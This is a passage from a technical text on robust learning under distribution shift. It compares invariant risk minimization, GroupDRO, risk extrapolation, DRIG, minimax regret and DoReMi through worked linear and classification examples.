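$$Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2$$

where $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the lowest squared error at $a=b=\tfrac12$, where its risk is 0.5. The causal predictor, $X_1$ alone, has a risk of 1. The effect helps because it contains the noise $N_Y$, about which the cause gives no information.

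An intervention now sets $X_2$ to a constant $c$. The risk becomes $1+(1-a)^2+b^2c^2$:

| Predictor | No intervention | $X_2=1$ | $X_2=-1$ | $X_2=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| $X_1+X_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

For any nonzero $c$, the risk after the intervention is at least 1, and only the causal predictor reaches 1. The causal predictor's risk without the intervention is also 1. So if the training data consist of the original environment and one intervened environment, the causal predictor is both the GroupDRO solution and the best equal-risk predictor. If $c$ can be arbitrarily large, every predictor with $b\neq0$ has unbounded worst-case risk.

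Arjovsky and colleagues state a general version. They consider all environments that interventions on the inputs can produce, and also let the noise in the label vary within a finite range. They say that, over this set, a predictor is invariant if and only if it has the lowest worst-case risk, and if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, under certain conditions, IRM minimizes the same quantity, the maximum risk over all domains.

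### What reweighting the training environments can reach

Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless argue that a worst-case objective over the *training* environments would never discover the invariance. Their example has the same cause, label and effect, but two environments without any intervention on $X_2$. The variances of $X_1$ and $N_Y$ both equal $s$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The risk is

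$$s\,\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2$$

The risk is linear in $s$, so any weighted average of the two risks is the risk in a single environment with $s$ between 10 and 20. The best predictor in that environment gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $s/(s+1)$, between 0.91 and 0.95. Because the risks are convex, GroupDRO's solution minimizes one of these averages, so it also relies almost entirely on the effect $X_2$. An intervention that sets $X_2$ to a million would therefore produce enormous errors. The same argument applies to objectives that subtract a fixed baseline from each environment's risk, since constants do not change the gradients.

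The reasoning is correct for these two environments, but it is weaker as a general objection to worst-case training. When $X_2$ is fixed at a nonzero constant in one environment, GroupDRO's solution also minimizes the weighted average that puts all its weight on that environment. Reweighting is enough because $X_2$ carries no information about the label in that environment. In general, whether reweighting is enough depends on whether some mixture of the training environments makes the effect useless to a model that already has the causes.

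Requiring equal risk does no better in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. The risk is the same at $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if both squares are zero, which requires $a=0$ and $b=1$. The only equal-risk linear predictor therefore uses just the effect, $X_2$. Its risk is 1 in both environments, while the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20. V-REx approaches this equal-risk predictor as β grows. MM-REx, whose extrapolated environment has $s=15+5k$, approaches it as $k$ grows, and at $k=17$ its coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.99. Negative weights extend the range of environments toward higher risk, which here means more label noise, and this makes the effect even more useful for prediction.

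### Equal risk in linear models

Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems under which equal risk does identify the causal predictor. Both rest on three assumptions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- The environments differ only by interventions on the inputs.
- The lowest achievable expected loss is the same for every input (*homoskedasticity*). Together with the second assumption, this makes the label equally hard to predict in every environment.

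The first theorem concerns linear models with squared error. It requires three interventions on each input variable, each setting that variable to a different constant. Any linear predictor with the same risk in all the resulting environments then has the correct causal coefficients, including zeros for variables that are not causes.

To see why, let $d_i$ be the difference between the true causal coefficient of $X_i$ and the predictor's coefficient. The prediction error is $\sum_i d_iX_i+N_Y$. If the predictor is not causal, at least one $d_i$ is nonzero. Among the variables with nonzero differences, choose the one that comes last in the causal order and call it $X_j$. Changing $X_j$ then affects none of the others. Write $S$ for the rest of the prediction error. When an intervention sets $X_j$ to $x$, the risk is

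$$d_j^2x^2+2d_j\,\mathbb{E}[S]\,x+\mathbb{E}[S^2]$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, and a quadratic takes any value at most twice. Three different settings of $X_j$ therefore cannot all have the same risk unless $d_j$ is zero.

The predictor $X_1+X_2$ in the table above shows why two settings are not enough. Its risk is $1+x^2$ when an intervention sets $X_2$ to $x$, so its risk is 2 at both 1 and −1, and also without any intervention. Its risk changes only at the third setting, $x=2$, where it is 5. Krueger and colleagues adapted the proof from invariant causal prediction, which compares the whole distribution of prediction errors between environments, whereas this theorem needs only the mean squared error.

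However, a model with 100 inputs would need 300 environments, and someone would have to arrange the specific interventions. The equivalent theorem for IRM does not require specific interventions, but the number of environments it needs also grows with the number of inputs.

Each assumption rules out a realistic difficulty. If a cause is missing from the inputs, its influence becomes part of the noise, and the noise level changes whenever that cause varies more in one environment than another. If the label's mechanism changes, say from $Y=X_1+N_Y$ to $Y=2X_1+N_Y$, no single predictor is correct in both environments. If only the amount of noise changes, the causal predictor is still correct everywhere, but its risk differs between environments, as in the example with variances of 10 and 20.

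### All interventions at once

The second theorem drops linearity but assumes equal risk over every possible intervention on the inputs. The predictor can be any function that outputs a probability distribution for the label. The loss must be a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. If the true probability is 75%, a forecast of 75% has an expected loss of 0.56 and a forecast of 90% has 0.65. The 0-1 loss is not strictly proper, because both forecasts predict the same label and so have the same expected loss.

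The proof has two steps. First, the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, because interventions on the inputs do not change the label's mechanism and every input is equally noisy. Second, any other predictor differs from the causal predictor on at least one input $x$. In the environment where an intervention sets the inputs to $x$, the causal forecast is exactly right, so the other predictor has a higher risk there.

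Krueger and colleagues use the second step to show that no other predictor satisfies their principle. By the same step, if the causal predictor has risk $c$ everywhere and every other predictor has a risk above $c$ somewhere, the causal predictor is also the unique solution of GroupDRO over this set of environments, so the two aims coincide. ERM may still choose a different predictor, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each environment. Krueger and colleagues point out that if nearly all the data came from the Colored MNIST training environments, ERM would still learn colour.

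When the noise is unequal, the two aims again favor different predictors. Take a single binary input that causes a binary label. The probability of label 1 is 90% when the input is 0, and 60% when it is 1. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.33 for input 0 and 0.67 for input 1, and interventions can set the input to either value. A predictor can only equalize the risks by raising its loss on input 0 to 0.67, which means forecasting about 51% or 99.9% instead of 90%. Under GroupDRO, any forecast between those two is optimal, including the correct one, because input 1 determines the worst case.

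More generally, if the label's mechanism is fixed, no predictor can do better than the causal one on the noisiest input. The causal predictor is therefore always a solution of the worst-case problem over all interventions, though it may be tied with many others. The equal-risk requirement, by contrast, excludes the causal predictor.

### When an effect is the better choice

The causal predictor is optimal here because interventions can disrupt every other relation. If the mechanism of some effect of the target never changes, using that effect to predict the target is safe and helpful.

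Jalaldoust and colleagues construct such a case with binary variables. The label depends on ten causes and a hidden noise bit. A variable $W$ copies the hidden bit, very accurately in the two training environments but no better than chance in the target environment. Another variable, $Z$, copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise, in every environment. Three classifiers have these error rates:

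| Classifier uses | Training 1 | Training 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Of these three classifiers, GroupDRO on the training environments selects the first, which fails in the target environment. The best equal-risk classifier is the causal one. V-REx selects the first classifier for β below 120, $Z$ for β between 120 and 1,600, and the causal classifier for β above 1,600. $Z$ has by far the lowest target error, but as on Colored MNIST, the training risks alone give no reason to prefer it.

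Jalaldoust and colleagues avoid guesswork by specifying which mechanisms may change. Their causal robust optimization method learned a predictor that uses $Z$, with an estimated worst-case error of 5%. The error cannot exceed 10% in any environment they allow, because $Z$ equals the label 90% of the time.

### Too few environments

Real datasets rarely offer three interventions per input. With fewer environments than the theory requires, a spurious combination of features can look perfectly invariant.

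*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with two sets of hidden features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The environmental features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label and the environment. If the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only environmental features even has a lower training risk than the best invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to other invariance objectives, including penalties on the variance and the standard deviation of the risks.

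Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features. For examples with label 1, the features have means (2, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second. For label −1, the means have the opposite signs. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but for label 1 their sum has a mean of 2 in both. Add an invariant feature with mean 1, and let every feature have variance 1. A linear classifier that uses only the invariant feature has an error rate of 16%. One that adds all three features has an error rate of 4.2% in both training environments.

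ERM with equal weights, GroupDRO and V-REx all select this second classifier, for every β, because it has the lowest mean risk and its risks are already equal. If the means change to (−2, 0) at test time, the classifier's error rate is 72%. Agreement between the two kinds of objective is therefore no evidence that a predictor is invariant.

The result for nonlinear functions is more negative. There is a predictor that is nearly identical to the best invariant predictor on the training data but behaves like ERM in any environment whose mean lies far enough away. Almost no training penalty can detect this predictor, because it differs from the invariant one only where training data are extremely rare. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical form of IRM can also do worse than ERM on problems with only two input bits. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning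 by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) reports that many IRM variants are highly sensitive to limited environment diversity.

### Guarantees for interventions of limited size

Assuming arbitrary interventions is often too pessimistic. When interventions are small, an effect of the outcome may still help predict it. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes two regression methods that guard against interventions only up to a chosen size.

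The first, *anchor regression*, uses variables called anchors that shift the system from outside. It splits the prediction error into a part that the anchors explain linearly and a remainder, and multiplies the squared size of the first part by γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. In a linear model, the solution minimizes the worst-case risk over shifts whose second moment is up to γ times that of the observed shifts, so γ = 4 covers shifts twice as large as those observed.

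*Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients* (DRIG) uses the risks themselves. One environment serves as a reference, with risk $R_0$, and the objective is

$$R_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\,(R_e-R_0)$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ are nonnegative and sum to one. For linear models this equals the worst-case risk over a set of interventions that grows with γ. The guarantee assumes that the other environments only add to the variation in the reference environment and never reduce it.

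The earlier example with one cause and one effect shows how DRIG relates to the other objectives. Let the noise $N_2$ in the effect have variance 1 in the reference environment and 3 in a second one, with equal weights. The DRIG objective is then the risk in an environment where this variance is $1+\gamma$, and its solution gives the effect a coefficient of $1/(2+\gamma)$:

| γ | Variance of $N_2$ covered | Coefficient on the effect | Same solution as |
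|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | training on the reference alone |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | ERM with equal weights |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | GroupDRO |
| 8 | 9 | 0.10 | MM-REx with $k=7$ |

As γ grows, the coefficient on the effect goes to zero and the solution approaches the causal predictor. V-REx has the same limit but approaches it slowly. Its coefficient is 0.24 at β = 10 and still 0.07 at β = 1,000.

At γ = 8, the reference environment has a weight of −3 and the other has a weight of 4. Their combination still describes a possible environment, because its variance is 9, which is a valid variance. DRIG's assumption about added variation thus removes MM-REx's problem of negative probabilities.

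If the anchors recorded only which environment each example came from, anchor regression would penalize only the *average* prediction error in each environment. That average is zero in both, so the coefficient would stay at 0.33 for every γ despite this change. DRIG is sensitive to the change because it compares squared errors.

Neither method necessarily finds the causal predictor. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, DRIG with $s=10$ as the reference relies more on the effect, as MM-REx does. This is right if the noise in the label may keep growing, but wrong if someone may intervene on the effect.

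### Quantiles, negative weights and repeated games

In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues proposed another compromise, quantile risk minimization. They treat environments as random draws from a larger population and minimize the α-quantile of the risk, the level that a fraction α of environments stay below. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median, and values near 1 approach the worst case. Unlike CVaR, a quantile does not depend on how high the risks above it are.

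With a handful of training environments, the method has to estimate the quantile from very few risks. If the risks follow a normal distribution, the α-quantile is

$$\bar R+z_\alpha\cdot\mathrm{SD}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the corresponding normal quantile, 1.28 for α = 0.9 and 2.33 for α = 0.99. This is the standard deviation penalty of Xie and colleagues. As α approaches 1, $z_\alpha$ grows without limit and the objective forces the risks to be equal. Eastwood and colleagues give conditions under which their method then recovers the causal predictor.

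If one used the observed risks directly, the same limit would give GroupDRO, because the highest quantile of a finite list is its maximum. So whether this near-worst-case objective becomes GroupDRO or equalizes the risks in the limit depends on the assumed shape of the tail. On Colored MNIST, the penalty must exceed two standard deviations to favour shape, so the version that assumes normally distributed risks switches to shape at about α = 0.98.

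In *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) approach causal discovery by minimizing a worst case over environment weights that may be negative, as in MM-REx. They consider only additive interventions, which add something to a variable without replacing its mechanism, and give conditions under which the best solution is the causal model. They prove that a standard gradient method converges to that solution even though the objective is not convex. This avoids the search through all subsets of variables that invariant causal prediction requires. The proof relies on their causal assumptions and does not extend to neural networks in general.

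A different analysis, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, favours ERM. They also studied interpolation and extrapolation as a repeated game, in which a player chooses a predictor and an adversary responds with a new test distribution. The adversary may use mixtures of the training environments for interpolation, and combinations with limited negative weights for extrapolation. According to the summary in their paper on IRM, ERM is optimal for both tasks in the linear setting, although extrapolation is exponentially harder. The game measures performance over many rounds in which the player keeps seeing new distributions, so the result does not settle which predictor is best for someone who trains once and then faces the single worst environment.

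### Making environments from one dataset

All these methods except ERM need several environments or anchors. Yang and colleagues study the case of a single dataset. They assume the label equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of the function's value. The causal predictor then has the same mean squared error on examples with low predictions as on those with high ones, so its risk stays the same under any reweighting of the data that depends only on the prediction. Each such reweighting acts as a synthetic environment.

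There are infinitely many reweightings, but it is enough to check subsets of the data with predictions below some threshold $t$. For a predictor $g$ with squared error $r$ and mean squared error $\bar r$, the penalty is

$$\int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le t\}\big]-\bar r\,P\big(g(X)\le t\big)\Big)^2\,dP_g(t)$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose, for example, that the half of the data with the lowest predictions has a mean squared error of 0.1 and the other half 0.3. At the threshold between them, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.1, so the penalty is positive.

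This is an equal-risk requirement, and adding the penalty to the average risk also gives a regularized worst-case risk over reweightings of the data. The two aims therefore coincide here too, but only over a narrow set of shifts, those that change how often different inputs occur without changing the relation between inputs and label.

Equal error across predictions is also not enough to identify the causal function. If all the noise in the example with one cause and one effect is normally distributed, the predictor $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ also passes the test and has half the causal predictor's risk. Yang and colleagues need an additional orthogonality condition to identify the causal function.

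When several real environments are available, the penalty can be computed within each and combined with DRIG, which covers the shifts seen between environments. In tests on gene activity data from human cells in which experimenters had disrupted individual genes, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

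## When some environments are harder than others

Some of a model's risk comes from noise that no model can remove. Photographs from one camera may be too blurred to classify reliably, or one hospital may record its diagnoses carelessly. Call the lowest risk that any predictor can reach in environment $e$ its *irreducible risk*, and whatever a predictor adds to that its *excess risk*. For squared error the two parts separate neatly:

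$$R_e(f)=\sigma_e^2+\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(x)-\mathbb{E}_e[y\mid x])^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma_e^2$ is the average variance of the label given the input, and training can reduce only the second term. GroupDRO and V-REx both use only the total, so they do not distinguish a high risk caused by the model's error from one caused entirely by noise. This leads to different mistakes in the two objectives.

Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels in one set of greyscale digits and 30% in another. A classifier that recognizes every digit correctly has risks of 0.10 and 0.30, and no classifier can do better in either set. A coin flip has a risk of 0.50 in both. The classifier's mean risk is 0.20 and the variance of its risks is 0.01, so its V-REx objective is $0.20+0.01\beta$. Above β = 30 this exceeds 0.50, and the coin flip has the lower objective. If the model can also guess on a random fraction of the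 inputs, minimizing the objective leads it to guess on some of them once β exceeds 15. Both thresholds are small compared with the penalty weights that Krueger and colleagues searched on Colored MNIST.

GroupDRO avoids this mistake because the classifier is better in both environments. It makes a different one when a predictor gains slightly in the noisy environment at a large cost elsewhere:

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean risk | Largest risk | Variance |
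|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Q | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

GroupDRO selects Q, which lowers the risk in environment 2 by 0.01 but almost triples it in environment 1. V-REx also selects Q when β is above 9.

### Linear models with unequal noise

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that risk extrapolation cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise. They tested it on linear models that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, in which, as in the previous section, a cause $X_1$ influences the label $Y$, which influences an effect $X_2$. In that section's examples, requiring equal risk led to the causal predictor when only the noise in the effect differed between environments, but to a predictor that used only the effect when the noise in the label differed.

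The experiments used several causes and effects, with seven trials per setting. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned weights when the inputs include all the relevant variables. The last column is for a version that subtracts the label's variance from each risk.

| What varies between environments | Weights on | IRM | Risk extrapolation | Risk extrapolation minus label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
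| Noise in the effects | causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Noise in the effects | effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in the label | causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| Noise in the label | effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

The correct weight on an effect is zero, so an error of 19.152 means that the weights risk extrapolation put on effects had a typical size of about 4.4. In a harder version, where each input mixes causes and effects, risk extrapolation had an error of 7.76 and IRM had an error of 0.04. Unequal label noise also hurt IRM, but far less.

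IRM works better here because it requires the same final classifier to be optimal in every environment, not to have the same risk in each. More noise in the label raises the risk of $X_1$ as a predictor of $Y$, but the best coefficient when $X_1$ is the only predictor is still 1.

Risk extrapolation can do well even when noise is unequal. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents on two simulated robot-control tasks, in which both the noise and the distribution of inputs vary as the agent acts. Risk extrapolation did better than both IRM and ERM on these tasks. They suggest that its robustness to changes in the inputs outweighed the problem with noise, although the experiment did not separate the two effects.

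### Subtracting a baseline

The obvious remedy is to subtract an estimate of each environment's irreducible risk, $r_e$, and apply the objectives to what remains. GroupDRO then minimizes the largest value of $R_e-r_e$, and V-REx penalizes the variance of $R_e-r_e$. If the lowest achievable risks in the example with P and Q are 0.10 and 0.28, the excess risks are:

| Predictor | Excess in environment 1 | Excess in environment 2 | Largest excess | Variance of excesses |
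|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Q | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.0081 |

Both objectives now favour P, and V-REx does so for every β. They likewise favour the digit classifier over the coin flip, because the digit classifier's excess risks are both zero.

The baselines also change the weights during training. For predictor P at β = 10, V-REx without baselines gives environment 1 a weight of −0.5 and environment 2 a weight of 1.5, so it pushes up the risk in environment 1. With the baselines, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

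But whether Q was a mistake depends on the purpose. Q still has the lower worst-case risk across all mixtures of the two environments. Someone harmed by every error may care about total risk, whatever its source. Excess risk better measures how much harm a different model could have avoided.

Arjovsky and colleagues include such baselines in their general form of the worst-case objective, $\max_e(R_e-r_e)$, and note that suitable values stop noisy environments from dominating. Setting every baseline to zero gives GroupDRO. Sagawa and colleagues instead *add* a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's loss, to compensate for overfitting in small groups rather than for noise. DRIG, from the previous section, also subtracts a risk, but that risk is the same predictor's in the reference environment, so the difference does not measure avoidable loss.

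### Explained variance as a baseline

Maximin regression, an early worst-case method, uses the variance of the label as its baseline, which is the risk of always predicting the mean. Noise adds the same amount to this risk and to the model's risk, so it cancels in their difference, the explained variance.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann compare this with another objective, which subtracts only the noise and minimizes the largest remaining error. The two can give quite different answers. Take one input $X$ with variance 1. In environment 1, $Y=X$ without noise. In environment 2, $Y=3X$ plus noise with variance 10. The predictor is $bX$:

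| Objective | Chosen $b$ | Risk, environment 1 | Risk, environment 2 | Explained variance, environment 1 | Explained variance, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case risk | 3 | 4 | 10 | −3 | 9 |
| Smallest worst-case excess | 2 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Largest minimum explained variance | 1 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 5 |

GroupDRO fits only the noisy environment and does worse in environment 1 than a constant prediction. Subtracting the noise gives a compromise halfway between the two effects. Maximin regression keeps only the part of the effect that both environments share.

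Meinshausen and Bühlmann prefer explained variance partly because it is less sensitive to rare environments. Adding a third environment with an effect of 11 would move the excess-risk solution from 2 to 6, but the maximin regression solution would stay at 1. They prove that, if the inputs have the same covariances in every environment, the maximin solution is the weighted average of the environments' coefficients that is closest to zero. Adding environments therefore either leaves the solution unchanged or moves it closer to zero.

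This result also gives a simple way to compute the solution. *Magging*, described in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015), fits a separate regression to each group and then finds the weighted average of these models whose predictions are closest to zero overall.

The same baseline failed in the risk extrapolation experiments, where it reduced the very large errors but introduced others, even where risk extrapolation had worked well without it. This is probably because the label's variance includes signal as well as noise. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example from the previous section, the causal predictor's risks are 10 and 20, and the label's variances are 20 and 40. Subtracting the variances from the risks gives −10 and −20, so the gap is still 10. This matters less for maximin regression, which does not need equal values.

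### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use the most direct baseline, the lowest risk that any predictor in the chosen class achieves in each environment. A predictor's excess over this is its *regret*, and their method minimizes the largest regret:

$$\min_f\max_e\Big[R_e(f)-\min_{f'}R_e(f')\Big]$$

In their example, the task is to estimate a mean under squared error. The first distribution always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its noise variance is 0.25. Only two estimates are available:

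| Estimate | Risk, first distribution | Risk, second distribution | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case objective selects 0.6, which is above both true means, because 0.6 is slightly closer to the noisy distribution's mean. V-REx would also select 0.6 for β above about 5.8. Minimax regret selects 0.3. If any number could be chosen, the worst-case objective would select 0.5, which fits only the noisy distribution, while minimax regret would still select 0.3, halfway between the two means.

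Regret has a weakness of its own, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three predictors. Their risks, with the small constant ε in the original set to 0.01, are:

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects predictor 2 because its risk in environment 1 is 0.01 lower than predictor 3's, although predictor 3 is much better in environment 2. This happens because predictor 1, which is useless in environment 2, has zero risk in environment 1 and so raises the regret of both alternatives there. Agarwal and Zhang regard GroupDRO's choice, predictor 3, as arguably the right one, and note that overfitting could produce predictors like predictor 1.

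Regret objectives can also be harder to optimize. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) considers a setting with labelled data from several sources and only unlabelled data from the target. Minimizing worst-case regret in this setting is NP-hard under general convex constraints on the possible targets, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The paper proposes a reward-based objective that also reduces the influence of unequal noise but remains tractable.

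### Estimating the baselines

In practice, minimax regret requires a separate model for each environment, or for each reweighting of the data that the designer wants to cover. The lowest average loss each model achieves is the baseline for its environment or reweighting. Agarwal and Zhang then alternate between fitting a predictor to the weighted data and updating the weights as GroupDRO does, but using each environment's regret instead of its loss. The solution is still a weighted form of ERM.

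Estimating a baseline need not make the final result less accurate. For bounded losses and a class of predictors of limited complexity, the worst-case regret approaches its optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training examples. For squared error and a convex class, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks like $1/n$, while the worst-case *risk* cannot generally converge faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. The rates differ because the same noise affects two similar predictors on the same examples, and subtracting one predictor's loss from the other's cancels much of it.

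These guarantees do not carry over directly to large neural networks, which can memorize random label noise, so a baseline measured on the training data can fall towards zero. Measuring the baseline on held-out data avoids this, but can overestimate the irreducible risk in small environments. For example, if the irreducible risk is 0.10 but a model trained on the environment's few examples only reaches 0.25 on held-out data, a shared model with a risk of 0.25 appears to have no excess risk there, and the objective does not penalize the 0.15 that is avoidable.

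The two objectives respond differently to errors in the estimated baselines. Let $\delta_e$ be the amount by which the estimated baseline in environment $e$ is too high. These errors lower the estimate of a predictor's largest excess risk by an amount between the smallest and the largest $\delta_e$. The predictor that minimizes this estimate therefore has a true largest excess within $\max_e\delta_e-\min_e\delta_e$ of the best possible. An error common to all environments doesn't change which predictor is chosen.

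For V-REx the damage also depends on β. Suppose a predictor reaches the lowest possible risks, 0.10 and 0.28, but the estimated baselines are 0.10 and 0.22. The apparent gap of 0.06 adds $0.0009\beta$ to its objective, or 0.09 at β = 100. Raising its risk in environment 1 to 0.16 removes this penalty and raises the mean risk by only 0.03, so the worse predictor has the lower objective. As β grows, the objective rules out all predictors except those whose risks differ by exactly as much as the estimated baselines.

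### When the best achievable risk is spurious

Subtracting each environment's lowest achievable risk can defeat the purpose of V-REx, even when those baselines are estimated perfectly. In the training environments of Colored MNIST, the lowest achievable error rates are 0.10 and 0.20, and the colour rule achieves both. Its excess risks are therefore zero, while those of the shape rule are 0.15 and 0.05. Minimax regret selects colour. V-REx on the excess risks also selects colour, however large β is, because the subtraction removes the difference in risk between environments that showed colour to be unstable.

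The baseline would preserve that gap only if it were the lowest risk achievable with *stable* features, which here is 0.25 in both environments. Anyone who knew that value would already know a good deal about which features are stable. Baselines of this kind therefore suit cases where the environments differ in noise and the designer trusts the available features. Krueger and colleagues think a version of their method might be designed to handle unequal label noise, but they leave this to future work.

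### Choosing training data for language models

Language models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from text in many domains, such as web pages, books and computer code. Some text is inherently less predictable than other text, so the domain with the highest loss may have little left to teach. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use GroupDRO with a baseline to decide how much of each domain to include. Their method has three steps:

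1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture of the domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with GroupDRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and average the domain weights over the whole run.
3. Train a large model in the ordinary way on data sampled according to those weights.

The excess loss for a domain with $T$ tokens in the batch is

$$\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy},j}-\ell_{\text{ref},j},\,0\}$$

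Clipping at zero provides the nonnegative losses that the GroupDRO algorithm requires, but it can reintroduce noise. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average difference is zero, but the average after clipping is 0.25.

The main experiment used The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. Each small model had 280 million parameters, and the large one had 8 billion. The share of general web text from Pile-CC rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's loss still fell in all 22 domains. Xie, Pham and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that learning from the domains in between helps with the rest. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points,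 and the large model matched the default mixture's accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

An ablation with 280-million-parameter models supports the use of a baseline. Choosing weights by the proxy's loss alone favours the hardest domains, and choosing them by low reference loss alone favours the easiest. Neither method did as well as using the difference between the two losses.

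However, the reference model's loss is only a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. If the best possible loss in a domain is 2.0 and a poor reference model has 2.6, a proxy with 2.7 appears to have an excess of only 0.1 instead of 0.7. The weights did depend on the models used. When the small models had 1 billion parameters, the share of OpenWebText, another collection of web pages, rose most, instead of that of Pile-CC. These weights helped the large model less than those from the smaller proxy, though they still beat the default mixture.

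On a second dataset with eight domains, the first round started from equal weights and did not clearly improve accuracy. Repeating the procedure with a reference model trained on the new weights brought accuracy to a level comparable to that of a mixture tuned on the test tasks.

DoReMi's proxy model was often poor. At 1 billion parameters, it had a higher loss in every domain than an ordinary model of the same size, yet the domain weights it produced still improved an ordinary model trained on the resulting mixture. DoReMi is therefore evidence that excess losses can help choose training data, but much weaker evidence that GroupDRO trains good language models directly.

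Later work found DoReMi's weights unstable. In *Chameleon* (2025), the share DoReMi gave to arXiv papers was 25% after the proxy had trained for 1,000 steps, 17% after 2,000 and 6% after 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights oscillated widely during training and that DoReMi required more than 87 times as much computation as the paper's own method. It also criticizes DoReMi for overfitting a validation set by giving Pile-CC a weight of 0.61, but DoReMi does not use a validation set to choose its weights. Both papers propose competing methods, so neither is a neutral test.

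## Why both objectives need regularization in large models

An *overparameterized* model has enough capacity to fit every training example, including the noisy ones. Once it does, the training risk is zero in every group or environment, so the largest risk, the mean and the variance are also zero. If losses are never negative, none of these can go lower, so the model minimizes the ERM, GroupDRO, CVaR and V-REx objectives together.

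Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but the argument still holds approximately. A group with $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples has an average loss of at most $n/n_g$ times the overall average. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 examples, so its training loss is at most 86 times the average. If ERM reduces the average loss to 0.0001, no group's loss exceeds 0.009, and GroupDRO can barely lower the worst group's training loss any further.

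Many models can fit the same data perfectly. One might recognize waterbirds by their shape, while another relies on the background and memorizes the few exceptions. The second fails on new photographs of waterbirds on land, but both have zero training risk in every group, so they score equally on both objectives. The model that training produces depends on the architecture, the starting parameters and the optimization algorithm. A training procedure's *implicit bias* is its tendency to arrive at some perfect fits rather than others.

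The usual remedy is *regularization*, meaning any change to training that limits how closely the model fits its data.

### Environment weights as the risks vanish

In V-REx, the gradient weight of an environment is $\frac1m[1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)]$, as derived earlier, so it depends on the absolute differences between the risks. Take two environments, the second with twice the risk of the first, and β = 100:

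| Risks | V-REx weights | GroupDRO weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4 | −9.5, 10.5 | 0, 1 |
| 0.02, 0.04 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0, 1 |
| 0.002, 0.004 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
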